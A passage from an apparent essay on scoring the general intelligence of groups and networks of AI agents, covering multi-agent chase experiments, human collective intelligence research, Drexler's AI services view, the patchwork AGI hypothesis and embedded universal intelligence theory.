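These results show that adding members can make every member perform worse, a possibility that any optimistic account of large groups must address. They do not show that this usually happens. The experimenters had tuned the learners to work alone, and they expected that other methods, including some designed for several agents, might do better. They also scored each agent separately in the presence of others, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula would require scoring the group as a single agent with a joint policy.

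### Groups that vote

A group that returns one answer is easier to score as a single subject. Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, a master's thesis that Hernández-Orallo supervised, left out the chase and learning. Halmes represented an agent by its probability of solving a problem of a given difficulty, an idea from the theory of human testing. The agents vote on the answer. When several problems are open at once, they also use a rule from research on insect colonies to decide who works on which. Under this rule, an individual takes up a task once the need for it passes that individual's threshold.

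Halmes asked whether a group could be much more intelligent than its best member, and whether it could be less intelligent. Voting allows both. Suppose three members answer a yes-or-no question independently and the majority decides. If each is right 70% of the time, the group is right 78% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the group is right 35% of the time. The same group can therefore be better than its members on easy problems and worse on hard ones, so its score depends on the test's difficulty.

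Adding members does not always help either. A fourth member who is also right 70% of the time leaves the group at 78%, if a coin toss breaks ties. If one member is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. This group would do best to ignore its two weaker members, but it has to know which ones they are. Halmes compared groups with and without information about their members' abilities, and with and without information about how difficult the problems were.

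He also treated choosing the right problem and specialising as a source of collective intelligence separate from voting and from adding members. This is close to the router's job, except that the members divide up the work among themselves. A tester therefore also has to decide whether to give the group one problem at a time, which can't show whether its members know how to divide up the work, or many at once, which may mostly measure that skill.

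### Ten agents against one

Chmait, Dowe and colleagues (2016), in *Factors of Collective Intelligence*, used the chase test again and got much more encouraging results. They compared lone agents with groups of ten agents of the same kind on a grid whose opposite edges connect. An agent earned 1 for sharing a cell with Good and 0.5 for being one cell away, and lost the same amounts at the same distances from Evil. They averaged the results of 1,000 tests of 50 rounds each.

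Some of the agents only searched locally. They looked at the cells around them and moved to the one with the highest reward, or at random if none stood out. Chmait and colleagues tried several ways for them to cooperate:

- Agents marked nearby cells with fake rewards, which did not count towards the score, to signal that Good or Evil was close.
- Agents held an auction in every round. The one that could see the highest reward won and chose the cell that everybody headed for.
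- Agents pooled everything they could see.
- Agents followed an oracle whenever it came into view. The oracle's own reward did not count.

The learning programs cooperated by using and updating a single table. The group's score was the average reward per member and per round. For $n$ members and $T$ rounds, with $r_{ij}$ as the reward of member $j$ in round $i$, this is

$$\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{T} r_{ij}.$$

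Chmait and colleagues give the size of the search problem in bits. Their values correspond to square grids from about 10 by 10 to about 30 by 30 cells.

| | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 | 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local searcher alone | 0.337 | 0.094 | 0.042 |
| Ten searchers, fake rewards | 0.403 | 0.143 | 0.058 |
| Ten searchers, auctions | 0.374 | 0.214 | 0.144 |
| Ten searchers, pooled sight | 0.383 | 0.312 | 0.211 |
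| Ten searchers, following an oracle | 0.573 | 0.167 | 0.073 |
| SARSA alone | 0.271 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Ten SARSA learners, one table | 0.451 | 0.101 | 0.035 |

Every group in the table beats the lone agent of its kind, but the best way to cooperate depends on the grid's size. Following the oracle works best on the small grid. On the largest, agents seldom come across the oracle, and pooling what they see gives about five times the score of a lone searcher. If the tester had tried only one size of grid, the ranking would have seemed to depend only on the groups.

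The presence of other agents helped these agents but badly hurt the learners in the nine-cell worlds, because the setup here was easier in two ways. Agents in the same cell did not have to split the reward, so all ten could stand on Good and earn the full amount. The learners' tables also recorded only the agent's position and the round, so the smallest grid had 5,000 possible situations regardless of the number of other agents. Neither difference has much to do with how intelligent the group's members were.

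Chmait and colleagues also ran an experiment in which all the agents started next to Good. The groups of searchers then did no better than a lone searcher, so their earlier advantage had come from finding Good rather than from following it. The groups of learners kept their lead over lone learners, and that lead was less sensitive to how complicated Good's movements were.

The results also depended on the length of the test and the size of the group. On the 20 by 20 grid, groups that held auctions did better than groups that followed an oracle for about the first 300 rounds, and worse after that. Groups ranged from 5 to 70 members. Larger groups generally scored higher, but most of the improvement came from the first few additions, and groups that followed an oracle hardly improved. Chmait, Dowe and colleagues had found earlier, in *Observation, Communication and Intelligence in Agent-Based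 Systems* (2015), that communication could significantly improve groups whose members perceived little of their surroundings.

Chmait and colleagues also arranged the same number of searchers in different structures. Groups in which all agents shared their observations with each other did best. Groups in which one agent controlled all the others, regardless of what they saw, did about as well as lone agents. In a tree-shaped hierarchy, where each agent received information from those below it, the agent at the top scored well above the group's average. About half the members were at the bottom, where they received no information, and their scores pulled the average down.

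This is the clearest evidence among the early experiments that a group's score depends on its organisation as well as its members. It is less clear that the groups were more intelligent than a single machine with the same resources. Ten searchers can see up to ten times as many cells as one, and a shared table can learn from ten agents' experience at once. The experiments did not give the lone agent a wider view or more training to match, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from cooperation and how much from the extra observations and experience.

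### A general factor in human groups

A group that does well at chasing Good might be useless at anything else. Testing whether groups have a general ability requires giving them different kinds of task. The best-known research of this sort is on people. Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. They summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across tasks.

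In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They tested 699 people, first in 40 groups of three and then in 152 groups of two to five, on tasks that included brainstorming, visual puzzles and moral judgements. One factor accounted for 43% of the variance in the first study and 44% in the second, which is typical of individual intelligence tests. If groups' results on five tasks were unrelated, each factor would account for roughly 20% of the variance in a large sample.

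The members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.15 with the group factor, so it explained about 2% of the differences between groups. The correlation for the most intelligent member was only slightly higher, at 0.19. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading other people's emotions and shared the talking more evenly. If these findings are right, nobody could work out a group's general ability by testing its members separately.

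Two papers in 2017 disputed these conclusions. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-examined the published results and argued that the evidence for one dominant factor was weak. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta accepted that groups differ in ability but disagreed about the cause. In three studies with 312 people, they found that individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups, and they found no support for the idea that taking turns to speak helps.

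Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues replied with a much larger analysis in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021). They pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. They also concluded that how a group works together predicts its collective intelligence better than its members' skill does.

The pooled analysis is the best evidence that the factor exists because it is so large, although some of the researchers behind it had originally proposed the factor. What causes the factor seems less settled. The gap between 2% and 80% is large, and the choice of tasks may explain part of it. If one clever person can solve a puzzle for everybody, using it to test a group largely measures whether the group contains such a person. A task that requires people to coordinate leaves more room for the group to do better or worse than its members.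 *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, Woolley's review of ten years of research, discusses ways of classifying group tasks, including a well-known scheme by the psychologist Joseph McGrath, which could help testers sample both kinds.

Differences in effort could also explain a general factor. Groups that make little effort do badly at everything, so a few of them in a sample would make scores on different tasks correlate. This would count as a real difference in intelligence under Legg and Hutter's formula, as it does with the bored child, but someone who wants to know what a group is capable of would see it as a flaw in the experiment.

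A general factor also differs from a high universal intelligence score, because the factor describes how a population of groups varies. A hundred incompetent groups could show a strong factor if some consistently did slightly better than others. A single group has no factor, however brilliant it is. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe made a related point when they objected to the idea of an IQ for machines. A person's IQ is a position relative to other people, and there is no comparable population of machines.

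Other psychologists question the separation between individual and group ability. In *Socially Minded Intelligence* (2024), William Bingley, Alexander Haslam and Janet Wiles argue that people can act sometimes for themselves and sometimes as members of a group, and that this flexibility is part of what makes both people and groups intelligent. This would explain why testing members separately can mislead, since a person's or a program's readiness to cooperate only shows when there are others to cooperate with.

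### Looking for the factor in groups of language models

Nobody appears to have established a general factor in groups of language models yet. Researchers have built many such groups and compared them with single models on benchmarks, but a comparison on one benchmark, or an average over several, does not show whether the groups that do well on one task also do well on the rest. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) argues that the field needs to move from "blind experimentation to rigorous science".

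The experiment would be easier to do with machines than with people. A researcher can run the same group thousands of times, erase its memory between tasks and replace one member while leaving everything else the same. The hard part is deciding which groups to include. Suppose half of them use a weak model and half use a strong one. The strong groups will do better at almost everything, and a large general factor will appear even if working together makes no difference. This is Bates and Gupta's objection again, and it would probably be stronger for machines because the gap between an old model and a new one can be very large.

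One could avoid this by giving every group the same model and the same amount of computation, and varying only how the members are organised. Any factor that then appeared could not come from differences between the members. It would suggest that some ways of organising a network are better in general, not just for particular tasks. If no factor appeared, the right organisation would depend on the task, as it did for the searchers on grids of different sizes. A network might then need to reorganise itself for each new task to be generally capable.

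### What a tester has to specify

A group with a shared input and output already has a policy, so defenders of the first view can say that group tests add nothing to the definition. They are right, but the group has a policy only once somebody has decided how many members it has and how they communicate. "Ten copies of this model" doesn't describe a test subject because it leaves out how the copies communicate, as "A and B" did without a router.

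The result should include the number of members, preferably as a series of scores for groups of different sizes. A score for ten members is a poor guide to a score for seventy, since in the early experiments the first few members brought large gains and later ones much smaller gains. The tester also has to say who can send what to whom. If every member communicates with every other, a group of ten needs 45 connections and a group of seventy needs 2,415. A group that scores well only because its messages use no resources and arrive instantly in the test may score much worse when messages take time or resources.

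Anyone testing a group must decide what reward each member receives while it works, because that reward affects what the member learns. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave each member of a cooperative group the group's average reward, and the learners couldn't tell what they had done right. Chmait and colleagues let each member keep its own reward. Legg and Hutter didn't have to make this decision because their environment sends one reward to one agent.

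The second decision is how to combine the members' rewards into a score for the group. On the largest grid, the ten searchers who pooled what they saw averaged 0.211 each per round, while an oracle on its own averaged 0.706. If the members' rewards are averaged, the oracle scores more than three times as high as the group. If they are added, the group scores 2.11, about three times as high as the oracle. An employer who pays for each machine would use the average and prefer the oracle, while one who only cares how much gets done would use the total and prefer the group.

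## The view that a network can be generally capable without being an agent

Adding up or averaging the members' rewards already treats the network as one test subject. The network's users may not care whether it is one. A customer who needs a translation, a bridge design and a mathematical proof wants each done well, whether or not a single agent does all three. Drexler (2019) built an account of general AI on this view in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that a large set of AI systems could together perform any task, including unforeseen ones, although neither the set nor any system in it would be a general agent.

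### General ability as a service

Drexler starts from how people make AI systems. Researchers and engineers develop, test and release them, and later replace them with better ones, as they do with other software. Each product provides a service, which is a task performed for a person or another program. Services are mostly bounded. A translation system, for example, is finished once it returns the translated text. It may need very broad knowledge, since translating a chemistry textbook well requires knowing some chemistry, but that knowledge doesn't give it any aim beyond the next translation.

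No fixed collection of services could cover every task, so the argument depends mainly on one service, the development of new ones. Drexler argues that if advances in AI will gradually automate all the tasks that people do, they will also automate AI research and development, which consists of such tasks. The work includes interpreting a client's request, asking about anything unclear, proposing a design, training and testing the system, and upgrading it after complaints. These are also bounded tasks that separate systems could perform.

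Together, such systems could supply new services on request. In Drexler's view, this is already general intelligence, because general intelligence is the ability to develop new abilities. He writes that the "C" in "comprehensive AI services" is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI.

This would answer Legg and Hutter's warning about bundles of special-purpose algorithms, but only if the development services are good enough to handle almost any request. Drexler infers that they will be from his opening supposition that AI will be able to automate everything people do. His argument is aimed at readers who already expect general AI and assume it must be an agent, and it gives readers who doubt that general AI is possible no reason to change their minds.

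### How a request finds a service

A network with millions of services needs some way to find the right one. Drexler suggests a technique that is common in machine learning, which is to represent both tasks and services as lists of numbers, or vectors, arranged so that a task lies close to the services that suit it. A usual measure of closeness between a task $q$ and a service $k$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

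$$\cos(q,k) = \frac{q \cdot k}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert k \rVert}$$

In a toy example, two numbers describe each task and each machine, one for how much it involves language and one for how much it involves medicine. Translating a hospital leaflet might be (0.8, 0.6). A general translator at (1, 0) has a closeness of 0.80 to this task, an X-ray reader at (0, 1) has 0.60, and a medical translator at (0.6, 0.8) has 0.96, so the medical translator gets the job.

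If there were no medical translator, the best match would be only 0.80. If the network required at least 0.90, it would pass the request to a development service, which might train the general translator further on medical texts. If that failed, the request would go to broader research services that could look for new designs and new training data. Drexler pictures the services as tiles that cover a space of tasks, with larger and slower tiles underneath to cover the gaps. Real vectors can have thousands of dimensions, but the search is still fast. He cites an algorithm that the Chinese company Alibaba used to recommend products. It finds the hundred nearest neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds.

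Matching by closeness has the same weakness as any other routing method: a service can seem to fit a task and still do it badly. Drexler proposes training the vectors until distance predicts performance. This is plausible for common tasks with plenty of results to learn from, but less plausible for the strange, one-off tasks that are supposed to show that the network is general.

The slower tiles might take a month to produce a service. That delay would not lower the network's score under Legg and Hutter's formula, but it would greatly lower its score on a timed test such as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's.

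### What Drexler rejects in the definition

Drexler's reference list does not include Legg and Hutter. He criticises definitions from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at all intellectual activities, and from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). We therefore have to infer his view of universal intelligence, though this is not difficult. He keeps the requirement that a system handle a wide range of tasks, but rejects the assumption that any such system must be one persistent agent that learns from its own experience and tries to maximise a reward.

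Drexler's objection about learning is probably the most useful. He notes that people call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. In humans the two abilities occur together, but AI developers routinely separate them. His main example is self-driving cars. If a hazard turns up once in a thousand years of driving, a single car will almost certainly never encounter it. In a fleet of 10,000 cars, about ten will encounter it every year, and after a software update the whole fleet can deal with it.

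Under Legg and Hutter's formula, learning raises an agent's score when it improves that agent's own later rewards. But a car that met the hazard may be wrecked, and thousands of other cars benefit from what was learned. A tester who scored one car would therefore miss most of the learning. To capture it, the tester would have to treat the cars and the development centre as one agent with a single joint history. The formula allows this, but it is an unnatural way to describe a car company.

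Drexler also objects to the idea that AI systems seek reward. He points out that in reinforcement learning as developers practise it, the training algorithm uses reward as a signal to adjust a system, and the finished system does its job without receiving any. Rewards from different tasks also can't simply be added together. When DeepMind trained agents to play many Atari games, the games' scores were on such different scales that the researchers had to keep adjusting them during training.

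This view is a weaker objection to the definition than it might seem. Legg and Hutter's rewards are scores given by a tester, with the same maximum of 1 in every environment. The formula counts the reward an agent collects, whether or not the agent wants it. A translation system with no aims would score well in an environment that rewards accurate translations.

His remaining objection concerns the word "one". A client who deals with several AI systems can choose which of them to address, and can ask a competitor for a second opinion. Drexler argues that treating the systems as a single entity takes this choice away, so the two descriptions are not equivalent. A tester could put the choice back by making the name of the addressee part of each observation, and the network would then have a policy. It might still lack a single reward, since Drexler wants some services to work against each other,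 for example one that proposes plans and another that looks for faults in them. (Whose goal counts when members' aims conflict is a question in its own right.)

Drexler also expects a complete set of services to include one that coordinates all the others behind a seamless interface. From the customer's side, that network would have one input and one output. It would therefore be an agent in Legg and Hutter's sense, and the argument that their definition applies as it stands would cover it.

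The disagreement is partly about the word "agent". For Legg and Hutter, almost anything that turns inputs into outputs is an agent. Drexler mostly uses the word for something that persists, acts in the world and pursues goals about the future. A network of services behind one interface can therefore be an agent in Legg and Hutter's sense but not in Drexler's. The view that a network can be generally capable without being an agent is strongest for a network with no common interface, and therefore no obvious total reward to put into Legg and Hutter's formula. One could still list the tasks such a network can do, and the list might be as long as any person's.

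### What language models changed

Drexler wrote in 2019, just before large language models became prominent, and he expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. In 2023 he acknowledged that a single general technology was now translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions. He had also argued in 2019 that a general agent would be needlessly complicated, because somebody would have to pack every ability into one system. He conceded that language models had significantly weakened that argument, though not decisively. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable.

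He kept the main idea. Developers were adapting general models to particular jobs through further training and prompts, and connecting them with other models and tools, much as he had described. He summed this up as generality making specialisation easier. He also moved away from the picture of a flat space of tiles towards one in which known systems delegate to one another in fairly fixed patterns.

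Language models support Drexler's conceptual claim but weaken his forecast. A model that answers one question and keeps no memory of it is broadly competent, but it has no lasting goal unless a prompt or further training supplies one. This is general ability without a persistent agent, as Drexler said was possible, but it occurs in a single model, so the separation between competence and agency is not specific to networks. Drexler did not find the example entirely reassuring, because a model that can imitate all sorts of people can also act out an agent with dangerous goals when prompted to.

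### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, develops a later version of the view and cites Drexler's services as a precedent. It defines AGI as a system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. Its "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that this level of ability may first appear in a group of AI agents, none of which has it alone. Drexler mainly described what developers could build on purpose, while Tomašev and colleagues are more concerned with a network that becomes general without anyone planning it.

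The main mechanism is delegation. An agent that receives a task it can't do well passes it to one with more skill or better tools. If no agent is good enough, the agents break the task into parts or work on it together. Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report:

1. Agent A takes on the job and asks agent B for the data.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
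3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income.
4. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The group can produce the report although none of its members could alone. The agents differ largely in the tools they can use. B has a search engine, and D has somewhere to run code. If an engineer gave A both of these and a document reader, A might well manage without the others. The example shows only that a group can have an ability that its members lack as currently equipped. Whether the group can do anything that a single well-equipped agent could not is a harder question, and only measured comparisons can answer it.

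Tomašev and colleagues expect the tools and skills to stay spread out because a frontier model costs too much for most jobs. Businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough, which creates a market for specialised agents and for routers that direct work to them. Common protocols such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent make it easier for agents to find and use one another's skills. On this picture, AGI is a "state of affairs" rather than an entity, a mature economy of agents in which people mostly direct and check the work.

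The strength of this reason depends on prices. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively in their view, that the computing cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 on a frontier model today would cost about ten cents in five years. If a specialist does the same job for a tenth of the price, using it saves $90 now but only nine cents then, and finding the specialist and checking its work could easily cost more than that. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialists may still be slightly cheaper, but they accept that the network will stay sparse if agents are expensive to deploy and connect. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the newest models may keep getting larger and more expensive. That would preserve the advantage of specialists on jobs that don't need the newest model.

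A patchwork AGI may itself be an agent. Tomašev and colleagues say that its component agents might form something like a company, which could have aims of its own, or might only trade with each other in a market. The market is closer to Drexler's network, and Drexler himself made a similar comparison to an economy. He wrote that an economy tends to preserve itself and acquire resources, but that attributing a will to it for that reason would be like attributing one to an ecosystem.

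### How anyone would recognise it

Developers can test a single model before release, but a patchwork AGI might have no release date. Tomašev and colleagues think it could emerge gradually as skills accumulate, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better system for distributing tasks, and that people might not notice at first. They propose looking for a network that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to count as general. They would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and watch for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

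The test requires a network to cover nearly every kind of task and to do things that none of its members can do. A network can meet one condition without the other. Each of the invented networks below covers all 100 kinds of task.

| | Best member alone | At least one member alone | Whole network | Beyond every member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five specialists and a perfect router | 20 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
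| Five specialists who combine their work | 12 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| One near-general model and four helpers | 95 | 95 | 100 | 5 |

The proposed test clearly picks out the specialists who combine their work. It misses the specialists with a router, because for each task there is some member that can do it alone, even though the network is general and its best member covers only a fifth of the range. Routing is the simplest form of delegation that Tomašev and colleagues describe, so the test as worded would miss one of the main things they want to detect. It would probably also miss the network built around a near-general model, which is just as capable but gets most of its range from one member.

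A simple repair is to ask separately whether the network covers enough domains and whether any single member does. If the network does and no member does, the network is a patchwork AGI, whether its members combine their work or only divide it up. The number of tasks that no member can do alone is still worth recording, because it indicates how much the group depends on real collaboration and how much on sending each task to the right member.

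A network that can call on people for whatever it can't do is trivially able to do what people do. Tomašev and colleagues would still accept a network of people and AI agents as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, provided that the people contribute only narrow or physical tasks while the AI agents set the objectives and coordinate the work. A network of pure services would not meet this condition, because its clients set every objective.

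### The premise that no single model came close

The hypothesis is most interesting if individual models are still far from general. Tomašev and colleagues said that none had come close to convincingly combining the abilities AGI would need, such as reasoning, memory, creativity and an understanding of other minds. Models could reason at PhD level on hard problems but make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. They also could not reliably complete long tasks. Most succeeded less than half the time on software engineering tasks that take a skilled person three hours.

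The figure for long tasks has dated quickly. METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own, put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). That is more than five times the older figure, but the exact ratio is uncertain because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

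A longer time horizon doesn't establish generality. It describes one broad type of work, and a system that succeeds half the time would not count as performing a task "routinely". It is also little evidence of whether a model still makes foolish mistakes elsewhere. But the premise gave a number only for task length, and that number is no longer accurate for the best models. The claim about breadth may still be right, but it needs newer evidence.

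Better models make a patchwork AGI easier to assemble, because each member can do more and needs less help. They also make it less likely to come first, because one model may reach the threshold before any network of lesser models does. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI achievements that include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and biomedical research in which several agents ran tournaments between hypotheses. Developers are evidently improving both individual systems and groups. The most likely outcome may be a network whose members are each close to general, which is nearer to Ngo's collective AGI than to a patchwork.

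### Objections to starting with a finished agent

Drexler accepts that agents exist but denies that general ability requires one. David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas made a more radical objection in *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015). They argued that the usual idea of general intelligence presupposes an agent already separate from its surroundings and a goal or range of problems that somebody has already specified. To explain how agents and goals arise, they proposed understanding intelligence as a process of self-organisation, in which interacting elements gradually form a distinct agent and come to distinguish what matters to it. They called this process open-ended intelligence and described it in terms of networks.

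The objection applies well to a network whose membership keeps changing. Suppose that a million AI agents trade services, and that over a year a few hundred of them settle into a lasting partnership. At the end of the year, a tester can treat the partnership as a single agent and score its policy. At the start there was no partnership to score, yet something in the network's activity produced a capable group that nobody designed. Legg and Hutter's formula can score that group but does not describe how it formed. Tomašev and colleagues advise watching for stable clusters of agents, which is a practical attempt to detect such groups as they form.

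Legg and Hutter could answer that a measure of intelligence doesn't have to explain how intelligence develops, just as a measure of height doesn't have to explain growth. They could add that open-ended intelligence has no score, so we can't use it to determine which of two networks is more capable or whether either is an AGI. Both replies seem right. Weinbaum and Veitas identified something that the definition leaves out, but they did not offer another way to measure intelligence.

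Trivedi and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of "solipsistic superintelligence", the idea of intelligence as the property of a lone agent. Legg and Hutter's definition already addresses this criticism because its environments include cooperative ones. An agent that performs very well alone but cooperates badly will lose reward in those environments, which lowers its score.

How much lower the weight is depends on how complex the partner is. A partner that copies the agent's last move takes only a few extra bits to describe, while one with the knowledge and habits of a human colleague might take millions. Environments with sophisticated partners would then count for almost nothing, unless a short program could learn to be equally sophisticated. Universal intelligence therefore includes the ability to cooperate, but mostly with very simple partners. The complaint is wrong about what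 the definition includes, but it has some merit as an objection to the weights.

### Services or agents trained as a whole

Developers might never build a generally capable network of services, even if one is possible, because something else works better. This prediction about technology affects how much the case matters, but not whether such a network would count as intelligent.

Before Drexler's report appeared, Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will beat systems that only give advice wherever speed matters, because an advisory system has to wait for a person to act. Branwen also argued that agents will be more intelligent, because choosing actions also helps a system think and learn. An agent can decide which data to learn from, which experiment to run and how long to spend on a calculation. A system that can't make these choices wastes effort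 on things it already knows.

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo considers jobs that offer little training data. Running a company takes years, and no developer can let an AI learn by running a hundred thousand of them. Ngo expects a system to do such a job only if it has learned general skills elsewhere and can apply them, as humans do when they run companies using skills that evolved for other tasks. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed Drexler's report in 2019, also took seriously the possibility that integrated agents, trained end to end, would outperform a collection of separate services.

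Drexler had answers to most of these objections. On speed, he distinguished tactical decisions, where a fast reaction can justify handing control to an AI, from strategic ones, where quality matters more and a person has time to choose among the options AI systems suggest. On training, he asked what it would mean to train one system end to end on conversation, driving and AI research together, since it would need inputs, outputs and a measure of success that suited all three. He thought developers would do better to train components in depth and reuse them. For instance, a system that learns only on roads may hardly ever see a child run after a ball, which is common in playgrounds. A separate component that understands people could learn about this behavior in playgrounds and supply that knowledge to the car.

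Drexler also argued that division of labour reappears even when nobody designs it. His example is a 2017 mixture-of-experts translation system, whose several thousand experts were identical in design but specialised in different features of language during training. He concluded that a single system for many tasks would contain much the same structure as a set of services, but hidden from view.

Language models have weakened the argument about training. One objective, predicting the next piece of text, turned out to suit conversation, programming and a good deal of science, so developers found a workable answer to the question that Drexler thought had none. His playground example now also counts against his argument, because a model trained on a vast range of text has learned about children and balls and can apply this knowledge to roads without a separate component to supply it. The translation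 system counts partly against it too, because end-to-end training found the useful division of labour, which did not follow the boundaries that an engineer would have drawn between services.

The argument about organisation has held up better. Companies still adapt general models to particular jobs, connect them to tools and run many copies at once. They tend to divide these networks by role, permissions and cost more than by basic ability, and the same model may write a program in one role and check it for errors in another. Networks of fairly general systems with narrow assignments are common, and it has become less likely that we will see the kind Drexler described, in which narrow systems are general only in combination.

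## Where the system ends and whose goal it pursues

Legg and Hutter's formula contains no rule for drawing the line between agent and environment. The line is obvious for a single program on a single machine, but less so in a network. When a company runs two copies of a language model, one to write programs and one to check them for errors, a tester could count the pair as one agent or as two, and the formula works either way. Moving the line in a network can change the score and even which actions count as intelligent.

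### One pair of machines, scored in two ways

Suppose two machines play one round of a game in which each can cooperate or defect. The rewards below are invented, and the first machine's reward comes first in each cell.

| | Second machine cooperates | Second machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| First machine cooperates | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| First machine defects | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each machine earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 1 and the other earns 0. If a tester treats the pair as one agent and averages the two rewards, the pair earns 0.6 when both cooperate, 0.5 when only one does and 0.2 when both defect, so mutual defection is the worst thing it can do. If the tester scores either machine alone, the other becomes part of its environment, and the scored machine earns more by defecting whatever the other does.

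Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe how to construct the environment that a single member faces, which they call its personal environment. One combines the shared environment with the policies of all the other members and averages over what those members might do. For one round and one other member, this comes to

$$\nu^{1}(e \mid a) = \sum_{b} \pi^{2}(b)\,\bar{\nu}(e \mid a, b).$$

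Here $a$ is the first machine's action, $b$ is the second machine's, and $\pi^{2}(b)$ is the probability that the second machine chooses $b$. The shared environment $\bar{\nu}$ gives the probability of each observation and reward $e$ for the first machine once both have acted. If the second machine cooperates half the time, the first machine faces the same kind of choice as a player at a slot machine with two levers, where cooperating earns 0.3 on average and defecting earns 0.6.

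In a longer game the other member can learn, so the payouts on the levers shift in response to the first machine's actions. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this undermines many standard learning methods, which rely on the environment's rules staying the same. Legg and Hutter's definition allows for it, because an environment can respond to the whole history.

A network of ten members has one policy as a whole and one for each member, and the formula can score all eleven. A member's universal intelligence hardly depends on the other members of its network, because the environment that contains them is only one term in an infinite sum, and that term has almost no weight if they are as complex as language models. A tester could instead report how well the member does in its actual network, but that would be its value in a single environment rather than a measure of general ability. The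 network's own score depends on how well it would do if somebody moved it intact from task to task.

### Ideal agents in one another's environments

Scoring members individually also exposes a gap in the theory of AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score. AIXI's predictions provably converge on the truth if the true environment had a positive starting weight $w$, a condition known as a grain of truth. The total prediction error has a limit proportional to $\log(1/w)$. With $w = 2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the environment's complexity, this limit is proportional to $K$, so AIXI can make more mistakes in complex environments but eventually stops making them.

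The guarantee fails when two AIXIs interact. Because AIXI is not computable, neither can consider an environment that contains the other, so each gives no weight to the environment it is actually in. They might still learn to predict each other, but the theorem does not ensure it.

Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't work. Suppose a designer gives the first agent the correct hypothesis about the second agent's policy. This changes the first agent's beliefs and therefore its best policy, so the second agent's hypotheses about the first are now out of date. Correcting them changes the second agent's policy, which makes the hypothesis the designer just added out of date too. To escape this loop, the designer needs a class of environments that already contains the ideal agents defined over it. Leike and colleagues found one in 2016 using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Fallenstein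 and colleagues had proposed. It answers questions about what a program is likely to output, even if the program consults the same device.

The agents in that solution still model themselves as separate from the world. Meulemans and colleagues also remove this separation. Each agent in their work forms hypotheses about a "universe", which assigns probabilities to the agent's own actions as well as to its observations and rewards. The agent predicts its own actions with the same model it uses for everything else, so its actions can be evidence about similar agents.

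The difference shows up when two exact copies play the prisoner's dilemma. If each treats the other's choice as a separate fact about the environment, both defect and earn 0.2 each. If each expects the other to do whatever it does, it compares only two outcomes, 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, and cooperates. Philosophers disagree about whether this second way of reasoning is sound. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because one copy's choice has no effect on the other's. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome, which here is cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential theory, partly because it allows these forms of cooperation and partly because it fits the way current AI models predict text. Anyone who prefers the causal theory will not accept that the agents Meulemans and colleagues describe are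 ideal.

The theory is particularly relevant to networks made of copies. Two unrelated programs of a million bits each take about two million bits to describe, but two copies of one program take only slightly more than a million, because the description can simply call for a second run. Shorter descriptions get more weight, so the agent starts out expecting a world that contains others like itself. Meulemans and colleagues express the similarity between a policy and its environment, informally and up to a constant, as

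$$K(\text{policy}) + K(\text{environment}) - K(\text{universe}).$$

For the two copies, this is roughly a million bits. Some link of this kind between the agent and its environment provably exists on every reference machine.

This partly answers the complaint that sophisticated partners have negligible weight in universal intelligence. If an agent counts itself as part of the universe, its description of the universe already includes its own program, and adding a partner that resembles it takes only a few more bits. But this applies to the agent's beliefs, not to Legg and Hutter's score. The score weights an environment by the length of the environment's own description, whichever agent is being tested, so sophisticated partners still have very little weight in it.

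Nobody can run these ideal agents, and weaker versions lose some of the guarantees. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for some environments and reference machines, an agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead may never settle on its best response. The theory also doesn't determine where to draw the system's boundary. It still defines a universe by one agent's actions and observations, so somebody has to decide whether that agent is one machine in the network or the whole network before applying the theory.

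### One model, two harnesses

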